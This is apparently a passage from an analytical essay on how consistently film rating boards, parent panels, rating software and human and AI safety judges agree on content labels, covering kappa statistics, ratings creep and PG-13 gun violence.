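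*The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* (Leenders and Eliashberg, 2011) compares nine countries' ratings of mostly Hollywood films from 1996 to 2000. The average minimum age ranged from 1.55 in France to 14.14 in the United States. The French sample had 93 films and the American sample had 227, but differences in the films are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 12 years.

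Leenders and Eliashberg also tried to explain why some boards were stricter. They found that larger boards gave more restrictive ratings, and that boards with experts in fields such as paediatrics or psychology were more lenient than boards of parents and other laypeople. But the study can't establish that expertise makes raters more lenient, because only France and Italy had experts on their boards, and they were also the two most lenient countries. Anything else the French and Italians had in common, such as a relaxed attitude to nudity, could produce the same result. The model also used six characteristics of boards and national cultures to explain differences among only nine countries.

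In 2014 Price, Palsson and Gentile used independent measures of the content of over 1,000 films to estimate how much weight each country gave to profanity, sex and violence when deciding whether a film was for mature audiences. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. The United States and Asian countries gave the most weight to sex. Scandinavian countries gave the least to sex and the most to violence.

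Price and colleagues call the American approach puzzling because, of the three, violence has the strongest evidence of harm to children. It is less puzzling if the American board is trying to predict parents' reactions, since sex worries American parents more than violence does. Their finding also means that the Swedish and American boards would rate the same films differently even if each applied its own weights perfectly. A low kappa between them would then reflect their different policies and would not show that either board was careless.

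A correlation between ratings and a single kind of content is harder to interpret. In *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, Follows describes a collection of ratings from 44 countries for 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023. In a companion analysis, he found that the correlation between violence and ratings was 0.72 in Finland and 0.71 in Sweden, but only 0.38 in Italy and 0.37 in the United Arab Emirates. Squaring these figures, violence could account for about half of the variation in Finnish ratings and 14% of the variation in Emirati ones. The Emirati correlation might be low because the ratings depend mostly on other things, or because they are erratic. Follows also built his measure of sexual content partly from data that rating boards had published. If he measured violence the same way, he was partly comparing some boards' ratings with their own opinions.

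Each year NICAM itself compares its ratings of 48 films with those given in Germany, Britain, Austria, Denmark and Sweden. When a Dutch rating differs, NICAM's staff look at the film again, but this never led them to change a rating in the years that Mulder and colleagues examined. NICAM can reasonably say that other boards consider whether a film is suitable, while it considers only whether a film might be harmful. But it could give that answer for almost any difference, so the comparison is unlikely to reveal a mistake.

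### Boards and parents

*A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings* (Walsh and Gentile, 2001) compared official American ratings with the opinions of 55 adults, most of them parents or grandparents. After five hours of training, panels of at least five rated 276 films, 253 television programmes and 166 games, each member working alone. Walsh and Gentile averaged the scores and converted them into traffic-light ratings for three age groups. Green meant a title was appropriate, yellow that parents should use caution, and red that the panel did not recommend it.

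| Official rating | Children's age | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (films) | 3–7 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| PG (films) | 8–12 | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| PG-13 (films) | 13–17 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| TV-14 (television) | 13–17 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| T, for teen (games) | 13–17 | 43% | 39% | 18% |

Walsh and Gentile thought a valid system would earn 100% green lights in every row, and concluded that the ratings were too lenient. That is a harsh test for films. PG-13 means "parents strongly cautioned", and a yellow light also advises caution, so a yellow light for a PG-13 film looks more like agreement than disagreement. If yellow counts as agreement, the panels agreed with 92% of the PG and PG-13 ratings. But half of the TV-14 programmes got a red light for teenagers, which is disagreement however yellow is counted.

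They also wrote that parents "unanimously agree" when the industry rates something as unsuitable for children. Their own figures for films fall slightly short of that, since the panels gave 5% of R-rated films a green light and 19% a yellow one for children aged 13 to 17. Violence was the main marker of disagreement between the panels and the industry. For G-rated films and the youngest children, disagreement depended on how much violence there was and how the film portrayed it.

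The panels were not a random sample of parents. The researchers recruited them through a local newspaper, and 35 of the 55 members had studied child development or worked with children. Walsh and Gentile's employer also published the panels' ratings as a guide for parents, so the two researchers were testing the industry's ratings against their employer's rival guide. However, 87% of parents in a separate random survey agreed with the panels' ratings.

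The panels' reliability figure, a Spearman correlation of 0.73, shows that raters put titles in a similar order, but not that they gave the same scores. If one mother scored every film one point more severely than another, their correlation would be 1 even though they never gave the same score. This matters when a system has thresholds, because the first mother would give red lights to films that the second let through.

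Ten years later, in Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study*, Gentile called a national survey "a stake through the heart of age-based ratings". Only 5 to 6% of parents in the survey thought that film, television and game ratings were always accurate. He argued that if parents disagree about the right age for different content, all age ratings must be invalid.

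This goes too far. Few people would call any rating system "always" accurate, and a board that promises to predict the majority's opinion can do so correctly while a large minority disagrees. But the disagreement makes the rating less useful. If 55% of parents would accept a film at 13, a PG-13 is the right prediction and still wrong for 45% of the families who rely on it. Those families need to know what is in the film, which is why Gentile prefers ratings that describe content.

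### Questionnaires and in-house ratings

One way to make ratings consistent is to have a program choose the age rating instead of a person. The American games industry tried this in the 1990s. Federman's *Media Ratings Systems* describes how publishers answered a computerised questionnaire about the violence, sex and language in a game, and a program used their answers to determine the rating. Auditors checked a random selection of games, and a publisher that had lied could face a fine and have to relabel its stock.

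The International Age Rating Coalition now runs a questionnaire for games and apps sold online. A developer fills it in once, and the software produces a separate rating for each participating region. The same game may be rated 12 in one region and 16 in another, but both ratings come from the same answers, so the difference is due entirely to the regions' rules.

The software gives the same rating whenever it gets the same answers, so any disagreement has to come from the people answering the questions. The Dutch test results suggest that they can disagree a lot. Even if the software scored perfectly for consistency, we would still know little about whether two developers would describe the same game the same way. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer the milder description.

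Australia allows approved tools, as well as its Classification Board, to make official rating decisions. According to Australian Classification's *How a rating is decided*, these tools use "logic rules and algorithms" and assess the same six elements as the board, such as violence, language and drug use. Netflix has one of these tools, and Australian Classification's database entry for *Becoming Zlatan*, a Swedish documentary about a footballer, records an M rating for coarse language that Netflix sent through a direct computer link. A study could measure how well such a tool matches the board by having both rate the same few hundred films and then calculating a weighted kappa. Many of the films should be near the boundaries between ratings, because documentaries with a bit of swearing are probably easy to rate.

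In Britain, the BBFC lets some streaming services assign BBFC ratings to their own titles. Netflix has done so since 2019, under an agreement that now runs to 2028, and its entire British catalogue carries BBFC ratings. Amazon's Prime Video started a pilot in September 2024 and got permission to rate its own titles after completing it in July 2025. The board describes the pilot as successful, but its announcement gives no figure for how often Prime Video's ratings matched the board's.

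The BBFC has also developed a tool called CLEARD with regulators in other countries. One person watches a film and records what is in it, and the software then generates ratings and content advice for several countries. This is cheaper than having someone in each country watch the film, and it removes differences between viewers. But it takes away a chance to catch mistakes. If the one viewer misses a suicide scene, every country's rating will be wrong in the same way, and an outsider comparing the ratings would see them agree.

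### Whether counting produces more agreement

Raters seem likely to agree more about how often a character swears than about whether a scene is menacing. Federman thinks, more generally, that raters can apply descriptive labels, such as "mild expletives", more consistently than evaluative ones, such as R, because an evaluative rating also requires them to decide how much sex, violence and language each matter. His example is an episode of the sitcom *Ellen* in which two women kiss. ABC rated it as something many parents would find unsuitable for children under 14. He expects it would have got the same low score as a kiss between a man and a woman on the game industry's more descriptive scale.

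Federman gives reasons for this but no measurements, and some evidence is against it. Walsh and Gentile cite an earlier study in which about eight in ten television programmes with violent or sexual behaviour lacked the "V" or "S" label that the industry's guidelines called for. Few questions are more descriptive than whether a programme contains violence. However, broadcasters chose the labels themselves and may have preferred to leave them off, so the missing labels don't show that they couldn't recognise the content.

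Counting also determines only part of a rating. Two boards can count the same four swear words and still choose different ages, as the national differences in weights suggest. For *Industry Television Ratings for Violence, Sex, and Substance Use* (2016), researchers timed violence, sexual behaviour, drinking and smoking in seconds over 323 episodes of 17 programmes. They still had to judge separately how prominent the violence was, because duration alone doesn't distinguish slapstick from torture.

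Boards therefore keep some criteria that can't be measured by counting. Australian Classification rates impact on a scale from "very mild" to "very high", and lets purpose, tone and style affect it. The Motion Picture Association's *Rating Films Based on Their Content* (2014), written after complaints about the ratings of *Love Is Strange* and *Pride*, says there is "no cookie cutter way" to categorise films. Detailed instructions help, but raters can still disagree. *HarmVideoBench* (2026), a set of videos for testing whether AI models recognise harmful content, had four annotators, written tests for each category and a senior annotator to make final checks. The paper still says that subjectivity can't be removed entirely, because annotators may differ over which risks are acceptable and how far to look beyond the clip itself.

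None of these studies compared agreement on swear words with agreement on tone or harm in the same films. It is reasonable to expect more agreement about swear words, but these studies can't show how much more.

### What appeals and ballots leave out

A low number of complaints is poor evidence that ratings are right, though boards sometimes cite it. In 2017, coders for the Dutch system Kijkwijzer made 6,113 classifications, and NICAM changed 14 of them (0.23%) after complaints. NICAM's spot checks that year found errors in 10% of television classifications, 13% of cinema ones and 29% of those for video on demand. Even at the lowest of these rates, about 600 classifications would have been wrong, and complaints would have led to corrections in roughly one in 44 of them. Many of the errors may have been too small for viewers to notice or care about, which is another reason not to treat a lack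 of complaints as agreement.

American appeals reveal even less. Producers can ask only for a milder rating, so films rated too leniently never appear in the figures. Borderline films rarely appear either, because an appeal has to prove a clear error, and one panel might choose PG-13 and another R without either making one.

The ballots that American raters fill in before discussing a film would be much better evidence, but they are confidential, and the final decision can't replace them. Suppose nine raters start out split five to four between PG-13 and R. Of the 36 pairs of raters, 16 agree, or 44%. After a discussion, the four give way and all nine sign the same final ballot, which raises agreement to 100%. The discussion may have improved the rating, if someone pointed out a scene that others had missed, or it may have worn down the quieter raters. The final ballot would look the same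 in either case, or if all nine had agreed from the start.

Other boards have collected separate opinions and merged them. In the 1990s, according to Federman, three people rated each American video game independently, and a staff member turned their recommendations into one "consensus rating". Australia's film board handled disagreement more openly. It usually assigned three people to a film and, if they were sufficiently divided, convened a larger panel to watch it again.

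Parents see only the panel's decision, so the most useful test would have two panels rate the same film independently. Panels should agree more often than individuals, by an amount that depends on the film. If raters lean 60–40 towards R and vote independently, two individuals will agree 52% of the time, and two panels of nine, each deciding by majority, will agree 61% of the time. If raters lean 90–10, the figures are 82% and more than 99%. So a board could be almost perfectly consistent on most films but only slightly more consistent than chance on the ones people argue about.

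## How far people and models agree on AI harm labels

Film panels meet divisive cases only occasionally. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) deliberately sought them for *Paved with True Intents*. They ran a large collection of chatbot prompts through three classifiers and kept those whose average predicted chance of harm was between 35% and 65%. Six university students then labelled the prompts as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. The resulting dataset, AIMS, contains 1,275 prompts. For the 225 prompts labelled by more than one student, Cohen's kappa was 0.55 after the researchers merged the four labels into safe and harmful.

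The choice of prompts must have lowered that figure, so it is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary messages. Ferrao and colleagues also point out that most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale, but a one-point difference can still separate safe from harmful, because "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours. If the students used the two merged labels about equally often, a kappa of 0.55 means that two of them agreed on about 78% of prompts. On the rest, a filter that followed one student would have stopped a prompt that a filter following the other let through, or vice versa.

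Labels this uncertain can still be useful. When the researchers trained a classifier on the students' labels instead of the collection's original ones, its F1 score rose slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. But the students' labels covered more than danger. One prompt marked "completely harmful" asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back, which would endanger nobody. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec would probably have allowed the insult if the user was the one with the hairy back.

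### Automated judges

Few developers can pay people to read every reply, so they often use other AI models as judges. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five chatbots, with and without Wikipedia articles that might contain the answer. Three small open safety models labelled the replies. The kappa between Meta's Llama Guard and Ai2's WildGuard was 0.66. Google's ShieldGemma had lower agreement with the other two, with kappas of only 0.47 and 0.48.

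Over all topics, the three judges flagged similar shares of the replies. Within topics they often didn't.

| Share of replies flagged | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
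| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma seems to have flagged one of the 400 replies about fraud. It checks text against four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, but not fraud. So, as with the Swedish and American film boards, much of the disagreement comes from different rules. A developer who used only ShieldGemma might conclude that chatbots almost never help with fraud.

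The study counts a reply as unsafe if at least two of its three judges flag it. For fraud, Llama Guard and WildGuard nearly always both have to flag the reply, whereas for explosives any two judges are enough. This unintentionally makes the majority vote stricter about some crimes than others.

### High agreement with a low kappa

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) wrote software that plays a troubled client and tries to draw a chatbot counsellor into doing harm. The model GPT-4o-mini judges the results. To check its judgments, two experts read 100 of the conversations. Among the conversations they could compare, the model agreed with the first expert on 87%, with the second on 80%, and with a standard based on both experts on 78%. Yet the corresponding kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.33, 0.39 and 0.34.

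The published figures for the first expert imply these counts:

| | Expert: harmful | Expert: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Model: harmful | 75 | 5 |
| Model: not harmful | 7 | 4 |

The expert labelled 82 of the 91 conversations harmful, so chance agreement is about 80%. A judge that called every conversation harmful would have agreed with the expert 90% of the time, more often than the model did. The model found most of the harm, but it also labelled as harmful five of the nine conversations that the expert thought harmless. Nine is too few to show how it would label ordinary counselling.

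Some researchers prefer an adjusted kappa, which treats the two labels as equally common and equals twice the observed agreement minus one. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports both versions for two people who labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs and agreed on 92.6% of them. The ordinary kappa was 0.66 and the adjusted one was 0.85. The same adjustment would raise the first expert's kappa in *MHSafeEval* from 0.33 to 0.74 and hide the five false alarms, so it's better to publish the counts.

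In the study of 1,050 pairs, the two people seem to have ranked the responses in much the same way but drawn the line for harm in different places. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103, and their overall agreement implies that the first person also marked 93 of those 103. A few shared examples near the line might largely fix this disagreement.

Very high agreement scores need scrutiny too. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) reports that three people who labelled the same 100 Polish texts reached 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. They were reviewing labels that Llama Guard had already assigned. If they could see those labels, they may have agreed with each other partly because they accepted the software's choices. The texts also came from prompts designed to be either harmful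 or harmless, so probably few were borderline.

### Dangerous instructions and offensive speech

One might expect raters to agree more about danger than about offence, because whether something is dangerous doesn't depend on what people think of it. Several studies report agreement separately for different categories, though none was designed to test this.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) collected 60,000 replies from ten chatbots to prompts in 12 South Asian languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled all of them, and 18 bilingual people labelled a sample of 3,000. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), a Cisco study, gave people and models the same long definitions. It counted how often three raters were not unanimous about a user's intent in 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public test set. The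 table also gives the smallest disagreement consistent with the flagging rates in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. For example, if one judge flags 33.0% of the replies about chemical weapons and another flags 15.8%, they must differ on at least 17% of those replies.

| Study | Raters compared | Dangerous or criminal content | Offensive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | GPT-4o and people | Harmful instructions: kappa 0.71 | Offensive and hate speech: kappa 0.66 |
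| Berlin and Swanda | Three people | Non-violent crime: split on 30% | Harassment: split on 4%. Hate speech: 2% |
| Berlin and Swanda | Three models | Non-violent crime: split on 8% | Harassment: split on 4%. Hate speech: 1% |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Two judges furthest apart | Chemical weapons: differ on at least 17% | Hate speech: differ on at least 10% |

Only the top row shows higher agreement on dangerous content, and the gap there is too small to rely on. With around 300 sampled replies in each category, the difference of 0.05 has a margin of error of roughly 0.10. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used squared weights to give partial credit for near misses, harmful instructions scored 0.70 and offensive speech 0.61, but religious hate scored 0.69. Their categories also describe the prompts, while the raters were judging the replies. A refusal to explain how to kill someone is easy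 to label, even if the instructions themselves would be hard to judge. They report agreement between two people only as an overall kappa of 0.67.

The Cisco figures seem to show the reverse, but they aren't corrected for how common each category is. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so few of its conversations can have contained it. If each of three people flagged a different 2% of conversations as hate speech, they would disagree about every flagged conversation but still be unanimous on the other 94%. Non-violent crime is also a poor stand-in for dangerous instructions, since it ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs.

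A study of psychiatrists gives a better reason to doubt that people easily agree on what is dangerous. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, using a shared rubric with eight factors. They measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences between scores come almost entirely from the replies and not from the raters. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that they cite as the usual minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about replies on attention deficit disorder. The study didn't compare these replies with offensive speech, but it shows that experts can disagree even when the stakes are high.

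The existing figures don't show whether raters agree more on insults or on dangerous instructions. A fair test would give the same people equal numbers of each, with equal shares of clear and borderline cases. It would need over 2,000 items of each kind to detect a difference in kappa as small as 0.05. Even then, raters might not judge danger well, because they would be guessing from the text. Danger is objective because it depends on whether the instructions work, and nobody in these studies tried them.

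### Why raters disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreement into three kinds: raters may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. For each rater, the researchers trained a simple model that predicts the person's labels from features of the text, such as a mention of a weapon or a change of subject by the chatbot. Comparing these models shows which features one rater objects to and another doesn't.

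They applied this to DICES, an older dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. Raters were told to judge the chatbot's reply, but some called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something vile, even though the chatbot had answered safely. Clearer instructions should reduce this misunderstanding. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The experts who set the official labels had called those replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so these raters hadn't broken any rule.

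Harm labels depend on whether people judge the prompt or the whole exchange. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, existing labels for the prompts matched one person's labels for the whole exchanges only 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24. In most of the mismatches, a chatbot had responded safely to a malicious prompt, so neither label was wrong. A company needs prompt labels to find abusive users and exchange labels to learn whether its chatbot did any damage.

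Vague wording can make raters disagree even when they are looking at the same text. *IndicSafe* counts a clear and appropriate refusal as "safe" but also has a separate "refusal" label, so two careful raters could follow the guidelines and disagree. *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content* (Banko, MacKeen and Ray, 2020) describes a study in which raters who had Twitter's own definition of hate speech reached an alpha of at most 0.3. Another team used an eleven-point definition of racist and sexist attacks and reached a kappa of 0.84. The two studies used different material and statistics, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the definitions. But Banko and colleagues are surely right that each rater has to decide what a word like "toxic" means.

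Raters also lack information that would change their minds. The students who labelled AIMS had to infer what a user wanted from one prompt. The psychiatrists saw a single exchange, with no patient history and no way to find out what happened next. A reply that comforts one person might discourage another from seeking help, and raters can't tell from the text which kind of person is reading it.

Raters' backgrounds explain little of their disagreement about harm. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. People who used social media more or had met more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and the more educated gave lower ones. But raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the prompts explained 27%, partly because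 the prompts were chosen to range from harmless to appalling. Still, a developer who balances a panel by age, sex and politics will capture only a little of what makes its members differ.

Li and colleagues also found that child abuse, self-harm and crime raised ratings more than psychological or social harms did. People evidently treat tangible danger as worse, but they can still disagree about which prompts involve it. One of the prompts that divided the raters most was a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. Either a student or someone in danger might ask this.

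Some disagreement remains even when people understand the task and know their subject. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists who did the rating and found that each had a coherent approach. One put safety first, one stressed keeping the person engaged, and one gave weight to culture. With only one psychiatrist per approach, the study can't show whether the differences come from schools of thought or individual habits. But each rater leaned in a consistent direction, so hiring more people like them would make the average steadier without bringing individual raters into agreement.

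### Tighter rules or preserved disagreement

Berlin and Swanda think the way to fix most disagreement is to write better rules. Companies often define a category in a sentence or two, and each reader fills the gaps differently. Berlin and Swanda's definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with required elements, exceptions and worked examples. They have several models apply it to real conversations. When the models disagree, they look for the passage in the definition that caused the disagreement and let a person decide how to amend it. They also want models to do the labelling, because people can't keep such a long document in mind. Their own annotators flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, although the definition required one.

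The method made models much more consistent. With a paragraph-long definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long definition they disagreed in 0.4, the paper's headline 57-fold reduction. For non-violent crime, the rate fell only from 7.2 to 2.8. Some of the improvement may also come from flagging less, because the long definitions exclude fiction without a real target, hostility towards the AI and much else, and models that flag fewer conversations have fewer chances to disagree. Flagging less can't explain all of the improvement, since the harassment definition's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.65 as the team refined it, but a score of 0.65 still means many mistakes.

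After this work, three leading models still disagreed 191 times. In most of the cases the researchers checked, each model had cited a different passage of the same document, and a person could choose between their labels only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. A longer definition won't settle these cases unless somebody chooses a level of suspicion, which means deciding how many innocent users to turn away for each bad one stopped.

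Researchers on the other side think the usual remedy, a majority vote, throws away information. In DICES, a vote of 62 to 61 would produce the same label as a unanimous one. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups objected to some replies that the overall majority had passed, and training a model on the majority's labels would leave those objections out. Averaging also loses information. If one psychiatrist rates a cautious reply 5 for safety and another rates it 1 because it would drive the patient away, the average of 3 marks the reply as mediocre, which neither of them thought it was.

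Keeping the disagreement still leaves open what a chatbot should do. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive objections of under-represented groups to the majority's rules. In their models, a rule can only make a text count as unsafe, so every added rule makes the system stricter, just as each local censor's objections made Hollywood's Production Code stricter.

Whether to keep raters' disagreement or write a tighter rule depends on what they disagree about. If 40% of people find a joke insulting, that 40% is the correct measurement, and a developer can use it to decide which users should see such jokes by default. A tighter rule would make the labels agree by preventing those people from reporting what they think. But whether a weapon recipe would work is a factual question, so if 40% of raters think it would, a chemist needs to settle it. The raters' split is worth keeping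 only as a sign that nobody has asked a chemist yet. The psychiatrists' dispute is also partly factual, because patients' outcomes could in principle show which reply helps a suicidal person. Until someone has those outcomes, an average score would suggest knowledge that doesn't exist.

### What agreement between models shows

Automated judges often agree with one another more than people do. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models and a group of people rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were, and the models' ratings of a typical stereotype were closer together than the people's. The models may apply a standard more consistently, or they may have learned the same standard from similar data. When the question is what offends people, closer agreement may even be a fault, because judges that agree more than the public does will understate how divided the public is.

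Agreement between two judges is better evidence that a label is correct when their errors are independent. Suppose each judge is right about 90% of the time on yes-or-no labels. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so a label they agree on is about 99% likely to be correct. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every label, but each label is still only 90% likely to be correct. Judges trained on similar labels are somewhere in between. If the people who wrote the training labels overlooked harm in dull technical documents because nothing in them was shocking, both judges may have learned to overlook it too.

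Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies for this reason, and warn that models from one family share biases. That helps, but different companies also train on much of the same public text. Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because at least one judge must be wrong if the question has a right answer. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons, and every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies, even pairs from the same developer.

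Lee and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, check GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the counselling replies. The two models agreed on 41% to 62% of them, depending on which chatbot played the counsellor. Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement. By GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, more than 91% of the attempts to draw out harm succeeded against each chatbot. Using another judge could have produced a very different ranking of the chatbots or a much lower success rate.

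Agreement with people isn't always much more reassuring. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that its classifier agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It gives no figure, though, and experts may agree very little, as the three psychiatrists did. In the study of 1,050 pairs, the model judge agreed with one person on 95.4% of labels, more often than the two people agreed with each other. The model marked 163 pairs as harmful, while that person marked 161 and the other marked 103. The model and the first person may just have used a similar threshold for harm, which doesn't show that the threshold was right.

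Developers can test for shared mistakes by adding items whose answers they already know. To test danger labels, they could include safe-opening instructions that a locksmith has tried, some that worked and some that failed, all written in the same flat style. If two judges agree on every item but are wrong about half of them, they have learned to recognise such instructions but can't tell which ones work.

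## How rating categories have widened or loosened over time

Raters who agree on a label today might all have chosen a different one ten years ago. A category can change in two ways. Its scope widens when it covers something new, as when a board begins to count smoking. Its threshold moves when the same content gets a different label, as when a board gives a 12A to a fist fight that it once passed at PG. Changes of scope usually appear in the written rules, but a threshold can move while the rules stay the same, because raters decide what counts as "strong" violence.

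Critics of film ratings usually complain of "ratings creep", in which a rating comes to allow stronger material, so that PG-13 includes films that would once have been rated R. Critics of the word "harm" usually complain of the opposite change, that the word has come to cover milder cases.

### What got into PG-13

Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of Harvard compared the ratings of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003 with descriptions of their content on Screen It! and Kids-in-Mind, two websites for parents. Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’* (2004) reports that they found violence had increased in PG and PG-13 films, sex in PG, PG-13 and R-rated films, and swearing in PG-13 and R-rated films. They concluded that the Motion Picture Association's board had become more lenient. According to Esensten's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, they thought the PG-13 films of 2003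 might have been rated R in 1992.

A rising average doesn't prove that a threshold moved. Suppose three PG-13 films score 40, 50 and 60 for violence, an average of 50, and an R-rated film scores 70. If the board starts giving the film at 70 a PG-13, the PG-13 average rises to 55. But it would also rise to 55 if the board changed nothing and the studios made the two milder PG-13 films more violent, at 50 and 55. Studios may have had a reason to do that, since Thompson and Yokota found that PG-13 and R-rated films with violence as their only rating reason earned significantly more than the rest.

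If the mildest R-rated films start getting a PG-13 instead, the average film in both categories becomes more explicit. *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* examined how explicit the violence and sex were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. It found that violence in R-rated films had increased, and that films that would once have been rated R were increasingly rated PG-13. It found no such pattern for sex. Among 45 PG-13 films from 1988, 1997 and 2006, violence also rose significantly after 1988, but other adult content did not.

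The evidence for ratings creep is therefore fairly strong for violence but much weaker for sex and swearing. The Harvard study covered more films, so it could detect smaller changes, but it relied on websites whose own standards may have changed. In *Ratings Creep?*, the Catholic film critic SDG points out that Screen It!'s reviewers admitted to recording religious swearing more carefully than when they started. Reviewers who grow more thorough will report more swearing in later films even if the characters swear no more often.

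SDG also objected to the pairs of films that Thompson used as illustrations. Thompson thought the G-rated *The Santa Clause 2* (2002) more violent than the PG-rated original of 1994, but in the original Santa falls off a roof and apparently dies, while much of the sequel's violence is slapstick. She also compared *Forrest Gump* with the thriller *Minority Report*, although *Forrest Gump* got its PG-13 largely for sexual content. These objections weaken the examples more than the averages, since a bad choice of two films is unlikely to affect a comparison of 1,906. But they show that a count of violent acts leaves out much of what a parent would want to know.

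Rating the same film twice, years apart, would be a better comparison. SDG lists several films that received a stricter rating the second time. Franco Zeffirelli's *Romeo and Juliet* went from G to PG, and *Psycho* went from the equivalent of a PG to an R. In the 1980s the board also gave a PG to several films containing a word that now normally requires at least a PG-13. Distributors choose which films to resubmit, so these cases can't show how common such changes are, but they suggest that the board became stricter about some things while becoming more lenient about violence.

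American ratings have also come to cover more subjects. Thompson and Yokota found depictions related to smoking in 79% of their films, but the Motion Picture Association had not given smoking as a rating reason for any of them. The association now lists smoking among the subjects on which its ratings should reflect parents' views. A cigarette on screen shocks few people, so the main reason to count it is that viewers may imitate what they see.

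Jack Valenti, who still ran the association in 2004, called the Harvard study "deeply flawed" and asked whether America still had "the same acceptability bar that existed 15 years ago". This is a good answer in principle for a board that follows parents' opinions, but Valenti needed evidence that those opinions had changed. He cited changes in television and the 1969 Academy Award for *Midnight Cowboy*, an X-rated film. Neither television schedules nor Academy voters are a good guide to what parents think. Valenti's answer also doesn't address Thompson's practical complaint that parents who judge PG-13 by the films of a decade earlier "are in for some surprises".

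### Shootings without blood

Later American research focused on guns. Daniel Romer and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania had coders divide top-grossing films into five-minute segments and count the segments in which somebody fires a gun and hits a character. Each segment counts only once, however many shootings it contains, so no film can score above 12 an hour. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films* (2017) gives the example of *G.I. Joe: Retaliation*, which has shootings in nine of its 22 segments, or about five an hour.

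The Columbian reports that the rate of gun violence in PG-13 films rose from 1 an hour in 1985 to 2.63 in 2015. The count treats the blasters in *Star Wars* as guns. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Dramatic rise of gun violence seen in PG-13 movies*, the rate had fallen since 1985 in G and PG films and had not changed in R-rated ones. The 1985 figure for PG-13 probably comes from about five films, because the researchers sampled 15 of the top 30 films each year and less than a third of the top 30 were PG-13 in the mid-1980s. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has described the rise up to 2012 as more than a doubling and, in *Rise in Gun Violence in Top U.S. Movies*, as a tripling.

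The board could have allowed even a real rise of this size without breaking or changing its rule. *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015* quotes the standard, under which a PG-13 film may contain violence "but generally not both realistic and extreme or persistent violence". The head of the ratings board told a journalist that comic-book violence was "neither graphic nor brutal". The rule therefore sets no limit on the amount of violence, such as shootings by superheroes, if film-makers keep it from looking real by leaving out the blood.

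Bloodless shootings are less likely to disgust an audience, so the rule makes sense if its purpose is to limit offence. It doesn't follow that they do less harm, and Annenberg's researchers called for studies of that question. One could argue that they do more harm, because a child learns a worse lesson from a shooting in which nobody visibly suffers.

The films themselves have also changed. By 2013–15, PG-13 films made up more than half of the top 30, while the share rated R had fallen from 40% in the mid-1980s to 23%. Between 2000 and 2021, gun violence as a share of violent segments in the top films roughly tripled across all ratings combined. Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased* reports a similar trend in dialogue since the 1970s. SHOOTonline's *Study finds PG-13 gun violence rivals R movies* notes that the earlier gun study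 sampled the most popular films, which reflect audiences' tastes as much as what Hollywood makes.

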